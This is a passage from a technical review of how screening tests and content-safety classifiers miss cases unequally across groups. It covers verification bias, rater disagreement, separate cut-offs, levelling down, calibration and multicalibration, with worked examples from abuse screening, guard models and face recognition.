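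These estimates rest on very few misses. The Wilson interval for 4 misses in 2,000 puts sensitivity between 61% and 91% in A, and the interval for B runs from 28% to 54%. The audit is just large enough to show that sensitivity is lower in B. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a medical example with 500 patients in which correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 91% to 57%. The correction used 5 misses among 40 patients who had a biopsy despite a normal scan. With 2 misses, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with 1, 87%. An audit that finds no misses always yields an estimate of 100%, which is usually a sign that the audit was too small.

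Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, reduced the amount of reviewing needed by using a trained classifier to sort messages into bands by score and sampling each band separately. Reviewers can then read more of the messages that are likely to be harmful, as long as the analyst weights each band by its true size. This saves the least work where the classifier is weakest. In romanised Hindi, where the guard models ranked hateful and harmless sentences almost at random, many misses would have very low scores, so reviewers would still need to read a lot of low-scoring messages.

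User reports are an easier way to find misses, but they give only an upper limit on sensitivity. If a platform correctly removed 800 messages and users reported 100 harmful ones it had missed, sensitivity is at most 800/900, or 89%. It could be far lower, because most missed messages are never reported. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) adds that even this limit is wrong if the 800 leaves out removals by another part of the company. Comparing these limits between groups is especially risky, because a community that seldom reports anything will appear well protected.

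Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, measured how many harmful posts a real moderation system missed. Bluesky, a social network, publishes its moderation labels, so the researchers could check 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones. They agreed with 84% of the labels, but the service had caught only 22% of the posts they judged harmful in the random sample. That 22% is uncertain because a random sample of 1,000 probably contains few harmful posts. In the same public data, 97% of the posts labelled "rude" were in English. Without a random sample in each language, we can't tell whether English speakers were ruder, posted more or were moderated more closely.

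Clinics can run the same kind of audit by giving the long questionnaire to a random sample of patients who screened negative. The Louisiana study had no verification bias among its participants because every man answered the CTS2, whatever his screening result. The Veterans Health Administration's routine records have this bias because staff ask the follow-up questions only after a positive entry.

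### Whose labels count

A miss rate is only as reliable as the labels that define a case, and people disagree about what is harmful. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built the DIVE dataset to study this disagreement over AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The raters scored 1,000 prompt-image pairs for harm on a five-point scale.

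If two groups of raters do not differ, a rater from one group has a 50% chance of scoring an image higher than a rater from the other, with ties split evenly. Rastogi and colleagues found that this chance was 55% for women compared with men, 57% for Black raters compared with White raters, and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The differences shrank when they asked raters how harmful other people would find the image.

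Small differences like these can still change whether an image is judged safe. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, as a company with a small panel might. Of the 450 pairs about bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panel usually called safe. Two automated classifiers and a panel of raters trained in safety policy all missed many of the bias pairs that the diverse raters considered harmful.

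A classifier's miss rate can depend on who labels the images. Suppose two groups of raters agree that 100 images are harmful, and the classifier flags 60 of them. The second group considers another 25 images harmful, of which the classifier flags 5. The miss rate is 40% by the first group's labels (40 of 100) and 48% by the second's (60 of 125). Neither figure is a mistake, so publishing only one means choosing which group's judgement to use.

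This happens less often than DIVE suggests, because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which the trained raters had disagreed. Group identity also explained little of the disagreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Black raters agreed with one another at 0.26 and with other raters at 0.23. The gap was wider for young Black raters, at 0.33 and 0.24. Agreement was low even within a group, so a panel of five people from one group represents that group's view poorly.

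Labelling errors can create a gap where none exists, even if labellers make them equally often in both groups. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones in each of two languages, and labellers wrongly mark 2% of harmless messages as harmful. If 200 of 1,000 messages in one language are truly harmful, the labelling errors add 16 false cases and measured sensitivity falls to 75%. If only 50 of 1,000 are truly harmful in the other language, the errors add 19 false cases and measured sensitivity falls to 61%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the labels and the difference in prevalence. Experts need to recheck a sample of all the messages labelled harmful, without seeing the classifier's decisions, because rechecking only its apparent misses would bias the result in its favour.

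Automatic tools are a weak substitute for that recheck. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to tell whether a gap came from the model or from bad labels. It was right in all 144 controlled tests. But when they gave it the wrong list of suspect features, it missed all 48 gaps that came from the model, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

### What matched tests control for

Matched tests rule out other differences between the groups' cases as the cause of a gap. In an identity-swapped test, such as Wang and Song's, two versions of a message differ only in the group they name.

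Matching also makes small differences easier to detect, because only the pairs with different outcomes affect the comparison. Suppose a classifier is tested on 300 unrelated messages, each in one version with a male victim and one with a female victim. It gives the same answer to both versions of 290 messages, misses 9 only when the victim is a man and misses 1 only when the victim is a woman. If the victim's sex made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, would happen about 2% of the time. The miss rates differ by less than 3 points, a difference we would be very unlikely to detect with two separate samples of 300.

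Swapping a word can change a sentence's meaning, though, so people should label both versions instead of copying the label from one to the other. The test also leaves out how members of a group write, and 300 invented sentences do not show how often the problem arises in real messages.

Comparing languages requires parallel test items, because changing one word can't turn an Arabic sentence into a Polish one. The multilingual version of HateCheck, for example, has the same types of sentence in every language. This keeps the kind of message constant without relying on machine translation, but the sentences in one language may still be harder to classify than those in another.

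Native speakers' accuracy on the same sentences helps show whether hard sentences or disputed labels explain a model's errors. In French, the speakers' balanced accuracy was only 0.70, because they judged 55% of the sentences labelled harmless to be hateful. All three guard models did about as well as the French speakers or better, so the French result reflects the disputed labels more than the models. In romanised Hindi, the speakers did well but the models were near chance, so hard sentences and disputed labels cannot explain most of that failure.

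To compare how well a classifier detects abuse of men and of women, researchers would need both messages with the genders swapped and real messages that experts have matched for severity. If the classifier missed more abuse of men only in the real messages, the cause could be the wording of those messages or poor severity matching. A second set of experts could regrade the messages to find out which.

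## What a separate cut-off can and cannot repair

An operator who has found a real gap in miss rates can close it without changing the test by lowering the cut-off for the group whose cases are missed more often. The increase in false alarms can be modest or very large, depending on why the test was missing those cases.

### Matching sensitivities on the ROC curves

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out the standard method. It needs only a labelled sample with each person's score, group and true status. The analyst draws a separate ROC curve for each group, chooses a level of sensitivity, and finds the cut-off on each curve that reaches it. Hardt and colleagues call the result equal opportunity:

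$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{case, group }A)=P(\text{flag}\mid\text{case, group }B)$$

Separate cut-offs can equalise the groups' miss rates and still leave their false-alarm rates different. Equalised odds is a stricter condition that requires both rates to match. Separate cut-offs can meet it only where the groups' ROC curves cross, and the curves may not cross at any useful point.

Hardt and colleagues get around this with a lottery. The operator sets two cut-offs for one group, flags everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and randomly flags a fixed share of the people in between. As *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) illustrates, a lottery lets a group reach any point below its own ROC curve, but none above it. Matching both rates therefore means bringing the better-served group down to the other group's curve. With a lottery, two people in the same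 group with the same score can also get different results.

### Two groups with the same miss rate

Suppose a test's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, among cases and among non-cases, and 5% of people are cases. In group A, non-cases average 0 and cases average 2.0. In group B, the averages are 0 and 1.2, and in group C they are −0.8 and 1.2. With $\mu_1$ for the cases' average, $\mu_0$ for the non-cases' average, $c$ for the cut-off and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

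$$\text{sensitivity}=\Phi(\mu_1-c),\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\Phi(\mu_0-c)$$

For every 1,000 people in a group, 50 of them cases, this gives:

| Group | Cut-off | Cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 42 (84%) | 151 (16%) | 22% |
| B | 1.0 | 29 (58%) | 151 (16%) | 16% |
| B | 0.2 | 42 (84%) | 400 (42%) | 9.5% |
| C | 1.0 | 29 (58%) | 34 (4%) | 46% |
| C | 0.2 | 42 (84%) | 151 (16%) | 22% |

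At the shared cut-off of 1.0, the test misses 42% of cases in both B and C. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 raises the test's sensitivity in both groups to its level in A. In C, this makes the test as accurate as it is in A, because C's scores were simply 0.8 too low. In B, the lower cut-off flags 42% of the people who are not cases, and fewer than one in ten flagged people is a case.

B's scores carry less information, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.92 in A and C.

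Each extra case caught also brings more false alarms as B's cut-off falls. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 catches about 7 more cases, with 15 extra false alarms for each. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches about 6 more, with 24 for each. A clinic that considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm should stop at 0.6, where sensitivity is 73%. Going lower would make the sensitivities equal but do more harm than good by the clinic's own standard.

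### Which pattern real tests follow

The false-alarm rates at the shared cut-off may help explain why B had more misses than A, and C many more. C had far fewer false alarms than A, which suggests that its scores were shifted. B had just as many false alarms as A, which suggests that its scores separated cases from non-cases less well.

NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter that Kim and colleagues tested on English dialects, shows nearly a pure shift, in the opposite direction from C. It caught more harmful prompts in African American English than in standard English but also flagged twice as many harmless ones. If the scores are roughly normal, harmful and harmless prompts are about 1.6 standard deviations apart in both dialects. A higher cut-off for African American English could then lower false alarms to the standard-English rate of 16%, while the filter still caught about 74% of harmful prompts,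 close to the 72% it caught in standard English.

*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) compares face-recognition methods for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. On a test set with four ethnic groups, separate cut-offs raised the share of true matches that one model recognised from 70.8% to 74.1%, at the same overall false-match rate of one in 1,000. On a second test set, the same model gained only 0.1 percentage points.

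The large Qwen3Guard's results in romanised Hindi, where its AUC was only 0.54, look like an extreme version of group B. It had slightly fewer false alarms there than in English, so false-alarm rates alone would have suggested shifted scores. But its scores barely separated harmful sentences from harmless ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off low enough to match its 91% sensitivity in English would also flag nearly 90% of the harmless Hindi sentences.

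A single cut-off can also leave a group with few misses but more false alarms, as B has after its correction. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) misses little harm in any group of languages. Across the non-English groups, the smaller version missed 1.9% of harmful content on average and the larger one 2.5%, but they flagged 23.9% and 19.2% of harmless content, well above their rates in English. False alarms were worst in Indian and Southeast Asian languages. A buyer who compared only miss rates would not see this difference.

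When scores are shifted, as in C, scores and labels alone can't show why. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with different causes but identical data on scores, groups and outcomes. Abused men might score lower on a questionnaire because they describe equally serious abuse in milder terms, or because they have suffered milder abuse. A lower cut-off for men treats equal abuse equally only in the first case. To tell which explanation is right, a clinic needs other evidence, such as the Toronto study's comparison of how men and women answer each question.

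### Tests too coarse to adjust

A short test such as the PVS, which already counts a score of 1 as positive, may have no usable lower cut-off. A clinic could instead raise the cut-off for women to 2. That might make the sensitivities more equal, but only by missing more abused women.

Hardt and colleagues also show that when a test gives only a yes or a no, the operator can raise its sensitivity only by flagging a random share of the people who tested negative. Raising the PVS's sensitivity from the 45% found in physically assaulted men to the 65% found in abused women would mean referring about 35% of the men who screened negative. The false-alarm rate among men would rise from 12–17% to 43–46%, and among the men who screened negative, those who had been abused would be no more likely to be referred than the rest.

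HITS offers more choice, with six cut-offs below the original 11 that don't flag everyone. But moving the cut-off by one point can change sensitivity a lot. Among the women veterans whom Iverson and colleagues surveyed, 12 of the 46 abused women scored exactly 6, so lowering the cut-off from 7 to 6 raises sensitivity from 52% to 78%, and no cut-off gives a value in between. A clinic that wanted 65% would have to flag a random half of the women who scored 6.

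A customer whose guard model returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has the same problem as a clinic using the PVS. The classifier in the earlier example catches 80% of harmful messages in one language and 40% in another. If it returned only labels, reaching 80% in the second language would mean sending about 66,000 unflagged messages to reviewers to find 400 harmful ones.

Changing the cut-off may have little effect even when a guard model produces a score. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, varied the cut-off for three models. The change strongly affected the results of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, which were trained as guard models. Their F1 scores peaked at a cut-off of about 0.1, far below the usual 0.5. The change hardly affected Gemma 3, a general-purpose model without such training, which flagged too much at every setting. Its scores probably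 cluster near 0 and 1, so moving the cut-off between them changes few decisions.

### Separate cut-offs by language

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured what happens when a cut-off set in English is used in other languages. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability for each possible answer to a fixed question, such as whether a request is harmful. An application accepts the most probable answer if its probability reaches the cut-off, and otherwise passes the question on, for example to a person. The test covered 17 kinds of task in 14 languages, with the same items in English and the other languages.

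For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest cut-off at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. At that cut-off, the models accepted 85% of their English answers. They accepted fewer of their Tamil answers (80%), but only 90% of those were correct, which is twice the English error rate.

A separate, higher cut-off for Tamil restored 95% accuracy, but the models then accepted only 60% of their Tamil answers, compared with an average of 73% across the 13 other languages. Tamil speakers would get equally reliable automatic answers, but they would more often wait for a person or go without an answer.

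The Tamil results show both problems from the worked example. From English to Tamil, the models' accuracy fell by 7.8 points but their average confidence fell by only 5.0, which left them too confident. Their confidence also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with the AUC falling from 0.895 to 0.853. A higher cut-off can compensate for the overconfidence, but no cut-off can compensate for the lower AUC. Some of the loss in accepted answers would have happened even with an unchanged AUC, because there were more wrong answers to screen out.

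These figures measure the accuracy of accepted answers, which is closer to precision than to sensitivity, and most of the tasks were unrelated to safety. They therefore don't show how many harmful messages a guard model would miss in Tamil.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found a similar drawback in three commercial systems that sorted the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages. Every language had its own cut-off, set for a 5% error rate among the requests handled automatically. The share of requests handled automatically was still 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

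Choosing a separate cut-off also takes labelled examples from each group. In the study by Du and colleagues, cut-offs based on 50 labelled items per language gave 93.7% accuracy on new items, instead of the intended 95%. Accuracy was 94.7% with 200 items and 94.9% with 500.

Those are averages, and a single cut-off can do worse. Yao and colleagues set each cut-off on about 500 items and checked it on the rest. The average error rate was 5.1 to 5.2%, close to the 5% target, but about half of the individual cut-offs had error rates above 5%. This is expected because a cut-off that only just meets a target in one sample is about as likely to miss it as to meet it in the next. Similarly, a clinic that chose a cut-off because it caught exactly 84% of abused men in one sample would have about an even chance of catching a smaller share in the next.

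An operator who wants to be surer has to choose a stricter cut-off than the sample seems to require. Yao and colleagues tried a procedure that starts with the strictest cut-off and moves to looser ones until one fails a statistical test. A cut-off with no errors passes only if the system has handled at least 45 labelled items at that setting. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability of 45 correct answers in a row would be $0.95^{45}$, just under the 10% risk the procedure allows. With 300 labelled items per language, the procedure found an acceptable cut-off in 63%, 55% and 11% of attempts for the three systems.

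To be 95% sure that a new cut-off catches at least 80% of abused men, a clinic would need to test it on at least 14 confirmed cases with no misses, because a cut-off that catches 80% has a 4.4% chance ($0.8^{14}$) of catching all 14. The Louisiana study had only 11 physically assaulted men, so even catching all of them would not have been enough.

### Separate cut-offs by sex

No published study seems to have tried separate cut-offs for men and women on an abuse or crisis classifier. Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *What You Train Is What You Get*, tried them on detectors of synthetic speech. In that setting, a miss is a fake voice that passes as real, and a false alarm is a real voice labelled fake. They trained 288 detectors on nine mixes of men's and women's voices, for 32 ways of faking speech.

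On average, setting the cut-offs to equalise detection reduced the gap between the sexes from 1.2 percentage points to almost zero. The gap in false alarms grew from 1.5 to 2.6 points. The detectors trained only on men's voices show how this happened:

| Cut-offs | Fakes detected, women's voices | Fakes detected, men's voices | False alarms, women | False alarms, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for both sexes | 94.2% | 97.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
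| Set to equalise detection | 96.0% | 96.0% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Set to equalise false alarms | 93.8% | 98.0% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

With a shared cut-off, these detectors missed more fakes of women's voices and wrongly flagged more of women's real voices, so they separated real from fake less well for women. Using separate cut-offs to equalise detection left women with more than three times the men's false-alarm rate, while using them to equalise false alarms widened the gap in detection from 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

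Fursule and colleagues also report that none of their six ways of setting cut-offs changed the gap in the equal error rate, which stayed at 1.3 points. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. They found this cut-off separately for each sex, so by definition the gap doesn't depend on the cut-offs an operator uses. The gap does suggest that the detectors separate real from fake less well for one sex.

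The error rates themselves may be too low, because some speakers probably appeared in both the training and the test recordings.

### The levelling-down objection

Detection rates became equal partly because the detectors caught fewer fakes of men's voices, 96.0% instead of 97.8%. This did not help women, because the detectors could have reached 96.0% for women without changing the men's cut-off. Changing it did reduce false alarms for men.

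Philosophers call it levelling down when inequality is reduced by making the better-off group worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) credits Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp with the objection that reducing inequality this way is not desirable. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to machine learning, using an imaginary lung-cancer test that misses more cancers in Black patients. Its developers first lower the cut-off for Black patients until any more false alarms would be unacceptable. Some gap remains, so they relabel some high-risk white patients as low-risk. This closes the gap by leaving more white patients undiagnosed, without helping any Black patients.

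In the worked example, raising A's cut-off from 1.0 to 1.8 would lower its sensitivity to 58%, the same as B's. The test would miss 13 more cases per 1,000 people in A, and B's results would not change. A report that gave only the difference in sensitivity would make this look like a perfect result.

Overall accuracy doesn't reliably reveal the harm either. *FYC* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors for faked images, checks for levelling down by testing whether overall accuracy falls. But when cases are rare, accuracy can rise instead. The higher cut-off in A would prevent 117 false alarms per 1,000 people, so accuracy there would rise from 84% to 94% even though the test would miss more cases.

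Levelling down can happen without bad intentions. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a rule of equal sensitivity doesn't specify how high sensitivity should be. Developers usually choose the most accurate option that satisfies the rule, which means changing uncertain decisions in both groups. Suppose A and B are the same size and a missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms. A's best cut-off is then 1.0, with 84% sensitivity. To equalise sensitivity with the lowest weighted total of missed cases and false alarms, developers would raise A's cut-off to 1.18 and lower B's to 0.38, which gives both groups a sensitivity of 79%.

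Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used software toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both narrowed the gap between groups by improving results for the disadvantaged group and worsening them for the other. Fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups, so readers can't see that one group's results got worse.

One reply to the objection is that requiring equality gives whoever runs the test a reason to improve it. Hardt and colleagues make this argument with American credit scores, where the "cases" are people who would repay a loan. A lender using one cut-off for all racial groups would earn 99.3% of the maximum possible profit. Equal sensitivity would reduce this to 92.8%, and equalised odds to 80.2%. The lender loses this profit and can recover some of it by predicting repayment better. The incentive is weaker for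 a clinic or a chat platform, because much of the harm from missed cases and false alarms falls on patients and users.

Sometimes one group can gain only if another loses. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses that limited resources make unavoidable from losses that only equalise a number. With a cut-off of 1.0 in both groups, the test flags about 370 of 2,000 people, half of them from A and half from B. If a clinic has staff for only 370 follow-up conversations, it can use separate cut-offs to give both groups a sensitivity of 70%. It would then find 35 cases in each group, instead of 42 in A and 29 in B. The total falls by about one, but B gains six. Whether this is fair is open to debate, but there is no good reason to miss more cases in A when B gains nothing.

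Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum instead of requiring equality. Every group must get at least a certain sensitivity, for example, and a group already above it loses nothing. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) objects that this leaves open which quantity needs a minimum, just as requiring equality leaves open what should be equal. A minimum for sensitivity alone would allow B's 42% false-alarm rate, so people in B who are not cases need protection too.

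Suppose the operator requires a sensitivity of at least 80% and a false-alarm rate of at most 30% in every group. A cut-off of about 0.36 meets both limits for group C, with 80% sensitivity and 12% false alarms. The same cut-off gives group B 80% sensitivity but 36% false alarms, and any cut-off that brings B's false alarms down to 30% catches fewer than 80% of its cases. To meet both limits for B, the operator has to improve the test or use a different one. Building the requirement into the model's training may still work where moving the cut-off fails. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) showed that correcting a finished model can give much worse results than training it to meet the requirement.

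## Why calibrated scores can still miss more cases in one group

An operator can avoid separate cut-offs by converting the scores into accurate probabilities for each group and then using one cut-off for everyone, such as a 20% risk of being a case. This works well when one group's scores are simply too low. But when one group's scores carry less information, the test can still miss far more of that group's cases, even if the probabilities are perfectly accurate.

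### Calibration within groups

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups as requiring probabilities to be accurate in each group. If a screen estimates a 20% risk of abuse for some men and some women, one in five of those men and one in five of those women should turn out to be abused.

Raw scores often fail this test. In the earlier worked example, 5% of people in each of groups A, B and C are cases. Cases score on average 2.0 standard deviations above non-cases in A and C but only 1.2 above them in B, and everyone in C scores 0.8 lower than they would in A. A raw score of 1.0 means a 5% risk in A, 8% in B and 21% in C.

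Platt scaling is a simple way to correct this. It works on the log odds of a probability, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and adjusts them with a slope and a constant:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=\alpha\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{old}})+\beta$$

For each group, the analyst chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fit that group's labelled examples. The same method can turn a HITS total into a probability by using the total in place of the old log odds.

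Suppose a classifier's probabilities are right for group A, and it uses the same conversion from scores to probabilities for groups B and C. Correcting the probabilities for C requires $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1.6$, which raises a stated risk from 5% to 21%. Correcting them for B requires $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=-0.7$, which makes the extreme probabilities less extreme, lowering 90% to 65% and raising 1% to 3%.

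Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, divides the log odds by a single number, the temperature. This is Platt scaling with $\beta$ fixed at zero. It can reduce overconfidence by moving scores closer to 50%, but it leaves a score of 50% unchanged. In C, the true figure for that score would be 83%, so temperature scaling cannot repair C's scores.

Both methods keep people within a group in the same order as long as the slope is positive, so neither changes the group's AUC.

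### Equal risk, unequal misses

With perfectly calibrated probabilities and a shared cut-off at 20% risk, the test gives these results for every 1,000 people in a group, 50 of them cases:

| Group | Raw score at 20% risk | Cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.78 | 29 (59%) | 36 (3.8%) | 45% |
| B | 1.90 | 12 (24%) | 27 (2.9%) | 31% |
| C | 0.98 | 29 (59%) | 36 (3.8%) | 45% |

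Calibration has removed the difference between A and C. The test still catches less than half as many cases in B as in A, even though the condition is equally common in both groups and every stated probability is right.

This happens because less informative scores give probabilities closer to the base rate. In B, both low and high scores are weak evidence of whether someone is a case. About 75% of people in B get a risk between 1% and 20%, compared with 39% in A. Fewer people in B have a risk under 1%, and fewer cross the 20% line.

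In the extreme case, a test cannot tell cases from non-cases in a group where 5% of people are cases, so it gives everyone in the group a risk of 5%. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the test misses every case in the group if the cut-off is above 5%.

The size of the gap depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5% risk, the test catches 84% of cases in group A and 73% in group B, a gap of 11 points instead of 35.

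In simulated patient records, Roy and colleagues found that better calibration did not reliably come with more equal error rates. They applied Platt scaling separately to patients with different kinds of health insurance, in 48 runs covering 16 diseases. Calibration improved in 33 runs. The largest difference between any two insurance groups in either sensitivity or false-alarm rate shrank in 19 runs, grew in 28 and stayed the same in one.

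Adding separate cut-offs reduced that difference in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to 22. This is unsurprising, because Roy and colleagues chose the cut-offs to minimise the difference, and Platt scaling is not designed to do that. The exact figures depend on how they simulated the patients.

An average calibration error can also hide a large error near the cut-off. Across the groups Roy and colleagues examined, predicted and observed risk differed by about 7 points on average, but by an average of 34 points in each group's worst band of scores. Many groups were small, so chance probably accounts for some of those large gaps. An operator who plans to flag people at 20% risk should still check calibration around 20%, because accurate probabilities for the many people near zero are little help in deciding whom to flag.

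### How prevalence ties the error rates together

Groups can also have different miss rates because the condition is more common in one of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that makes the connection exact. Suppose a group has $N$ people and prevalence $p$, and the test has miss rate $m$ and precision $v$. The test flags $Np(1-m)$ true cases. For each true case it flags, it also flags $(1-v)/v$ non-cases, by the definition of precision. Dividing the number of flagged non-cases by all $N(1-p)$ non-cases gives the false-alarm rate $f$:

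$$f=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

With the counts given earlier for the PVS in women, this is $\frac{62}{193}\times\frac{38}{40}\times\frac{40}{62}$, or 19.7%, as before.

If a test has the same precision in two groups but prevalence differs between them, its miss rates and false-alarm rates cannot both be equal across the groups, unless it gives no false alarms or catches no cases. Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that the tool's precision was the same for both groups.

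Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending, $p/(1-p)$, were about 63% higher for Black defendants. If a score had equal precision and equal miss rates in both groups, its false-alarm rate would also have to be about 63% higher for Black defendants. Both sides were therefore right about the numbers but disagreed about which ones mattered.

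Prevalence affects safety screening in the same way. Suppose 10% of one group and 5% of another are cases, and the scores separate cases from non-cases as well as they do in A. At a shared cut-off of 20% risk, a calibrated test catches 72% of cases in the first group and 59% in the second. A language with little hate speech could therefore have a higher miss rate even if the classifier separated hate speech from other text as well in that language as in others.

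This explanation doesn't work for B, which has the same prevalence as A. It may not explain much of a difference between men and women either, if the national survey figures of 7% for each sex over the past year are right. But severe abuse seems to be more common among women, so the prevalences may differ under a stricter definition.

### The impossibility result and its exceptions

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result without using a cut-off. They considered three conditions: the test is calibrated within each group, the average probability given to cases is the same in both groups, and the average given to non-cases is also the same in both groups. A test can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal prevalence.

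A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated group, the average probability equals the prevalence $p$. If cases get $y$ on average and non-cases get $x$, then $py+(1-p)x=p$, which rearranges to

$$(1-p)\,x=p\,(1-y)$$

If two groups share the same $x$ and $y$ but have different values of $p$, the equation can hold for both only when $x=0$ and $y=1$. Every non-case must then get a probability of 0, and every case must get a probability of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a test can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions.

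Equal prevalence makes the three conditions possible but doesn't guarantee them. A and B have equal prevalence and perfect calibration, yet cases get an average probability of about 36% in A and 14% in B. Giving everybody the same 5% probability would meet all three conditions, but it would make the test useless. Because prevalence is equal, the theorem does not make this gap unavoidable, and a more informative test for B could close it.

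### Calibrating smaller subgroups

Scores can be calibrated for men as a whole and still be wrong for some men. Suppose half the men in a clinic have a 10% risk, half have none, and the screen gives all of them 5%. Those scores are calibrated for men overall, but if the two halves differed in age, for example, the clinic could have used age to tell them apart.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes multicalibration to prevent this. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, in every subgroup from a large collection. Subgroups can overlap, as do men, people under 30, and men under 30 who live alone.

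The method starts by giving everyone a probability of 50%. It then divides each subgroup into bands by current probability and compares the average probability in each band with the observed share of cases. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, it shifts the probability of everyone in that band by the difference. It does not need to find the largest error first. Each correction can disturb other subgroups, so the method keeps checking until every band that is large enough passes.

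The process must end, because every correction brings the probabilities closer to the true ones. When a band's average is wrong by $\delta$, moving the band by $\delta$ to correct it lowers the band's average squared error by $\delta^2$. If each correction moves at least 1% of people by more than 5 points, it lowers the average squared error across everyone by at least $0.01\times0.05^2=0.000025$. That error starts at no more than 0.25, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

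Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound on the number of labelled examples needed to cover a set of subgroups. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so adding more takes few extra examples. Halving the size of the smallest subgroup nearly triples the bound, and halving the tolerance for calibration error multiplies it by about 45.

Unlike Platt scaling within a group, multicalibration can change how people in that group are ranked. In the clinic example, it would give half the men 10% and the other half 0%, which better separates abused men from other men. But it can only use information that the clinic has. An abused man who answers "never" to every HITS question will get the same probability as other men with those answers, unless something else in his record distinguishes him.

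### MCGrad at Meta

Engineers using the original method have to list the subgroups in advance. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGRAD* that many engineers at Meta struggled to do this. Their algorithm, MCGrad, needs only the relevant features, such as age and country, and finds the subgroups itself.

MCGrad adds the existing model's probability for each example to the features, then trains a series of small decision trees to correct the model's errors. For example, one branch of a tree might pick out users under 20 in one country whose current probability is between 10% and 20%, and raise their log odds if the model has underestimated their risk. These corrections can create new errors, so MCGrad repeats the process with the new probabilities as input. It stops when another round no longer improves predictions on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the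 original model's predictions unchanged.

On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the worst calibration error across a very large set of subgroups by 56% on average. The method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced it by 1.4%, but it was given only a short list of subgroups to correct. On the listed subgroups, it reduced the error by 36% and MCGrad by 54%, even though MCGrad was not given the list.

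Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. Tax and colleagues ran live experiments on one of Meta's platforms with 27 models that already used Platt scaling. The MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of them, and Meta adopted it for those models.

On a second platform, they compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. Expected calibration error fell in 86% of the models, and AUC rose in 80%. The median change in calibration error was a 54% fall, while the median change in AUC was a rise of only 0.17%. For a typical model, MCGrad made the probabilities much more accurate but barely improved the model's ability to tell cases from non-cases.

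The production results do not include miss rates by group, so they cannot show whether MCGrad helped groups whose cases the models had missed more often. Tax and colleagues did not test MCGrad directly on text or images, although they suggest it could work with numerical representations of both. A guard model that barely separates hateful from harmless sentences in romanised Hindi would probably need a larger improvement in AUC than most of Meta's models got.

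### One cut-off on risk or equal sensitivity

If calibrated scores still miss more cases in B, an operator has to decide whether to lower B's cut-off anyway. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that treating people with similar risks alike is often better, even if error rates then differ between groups.

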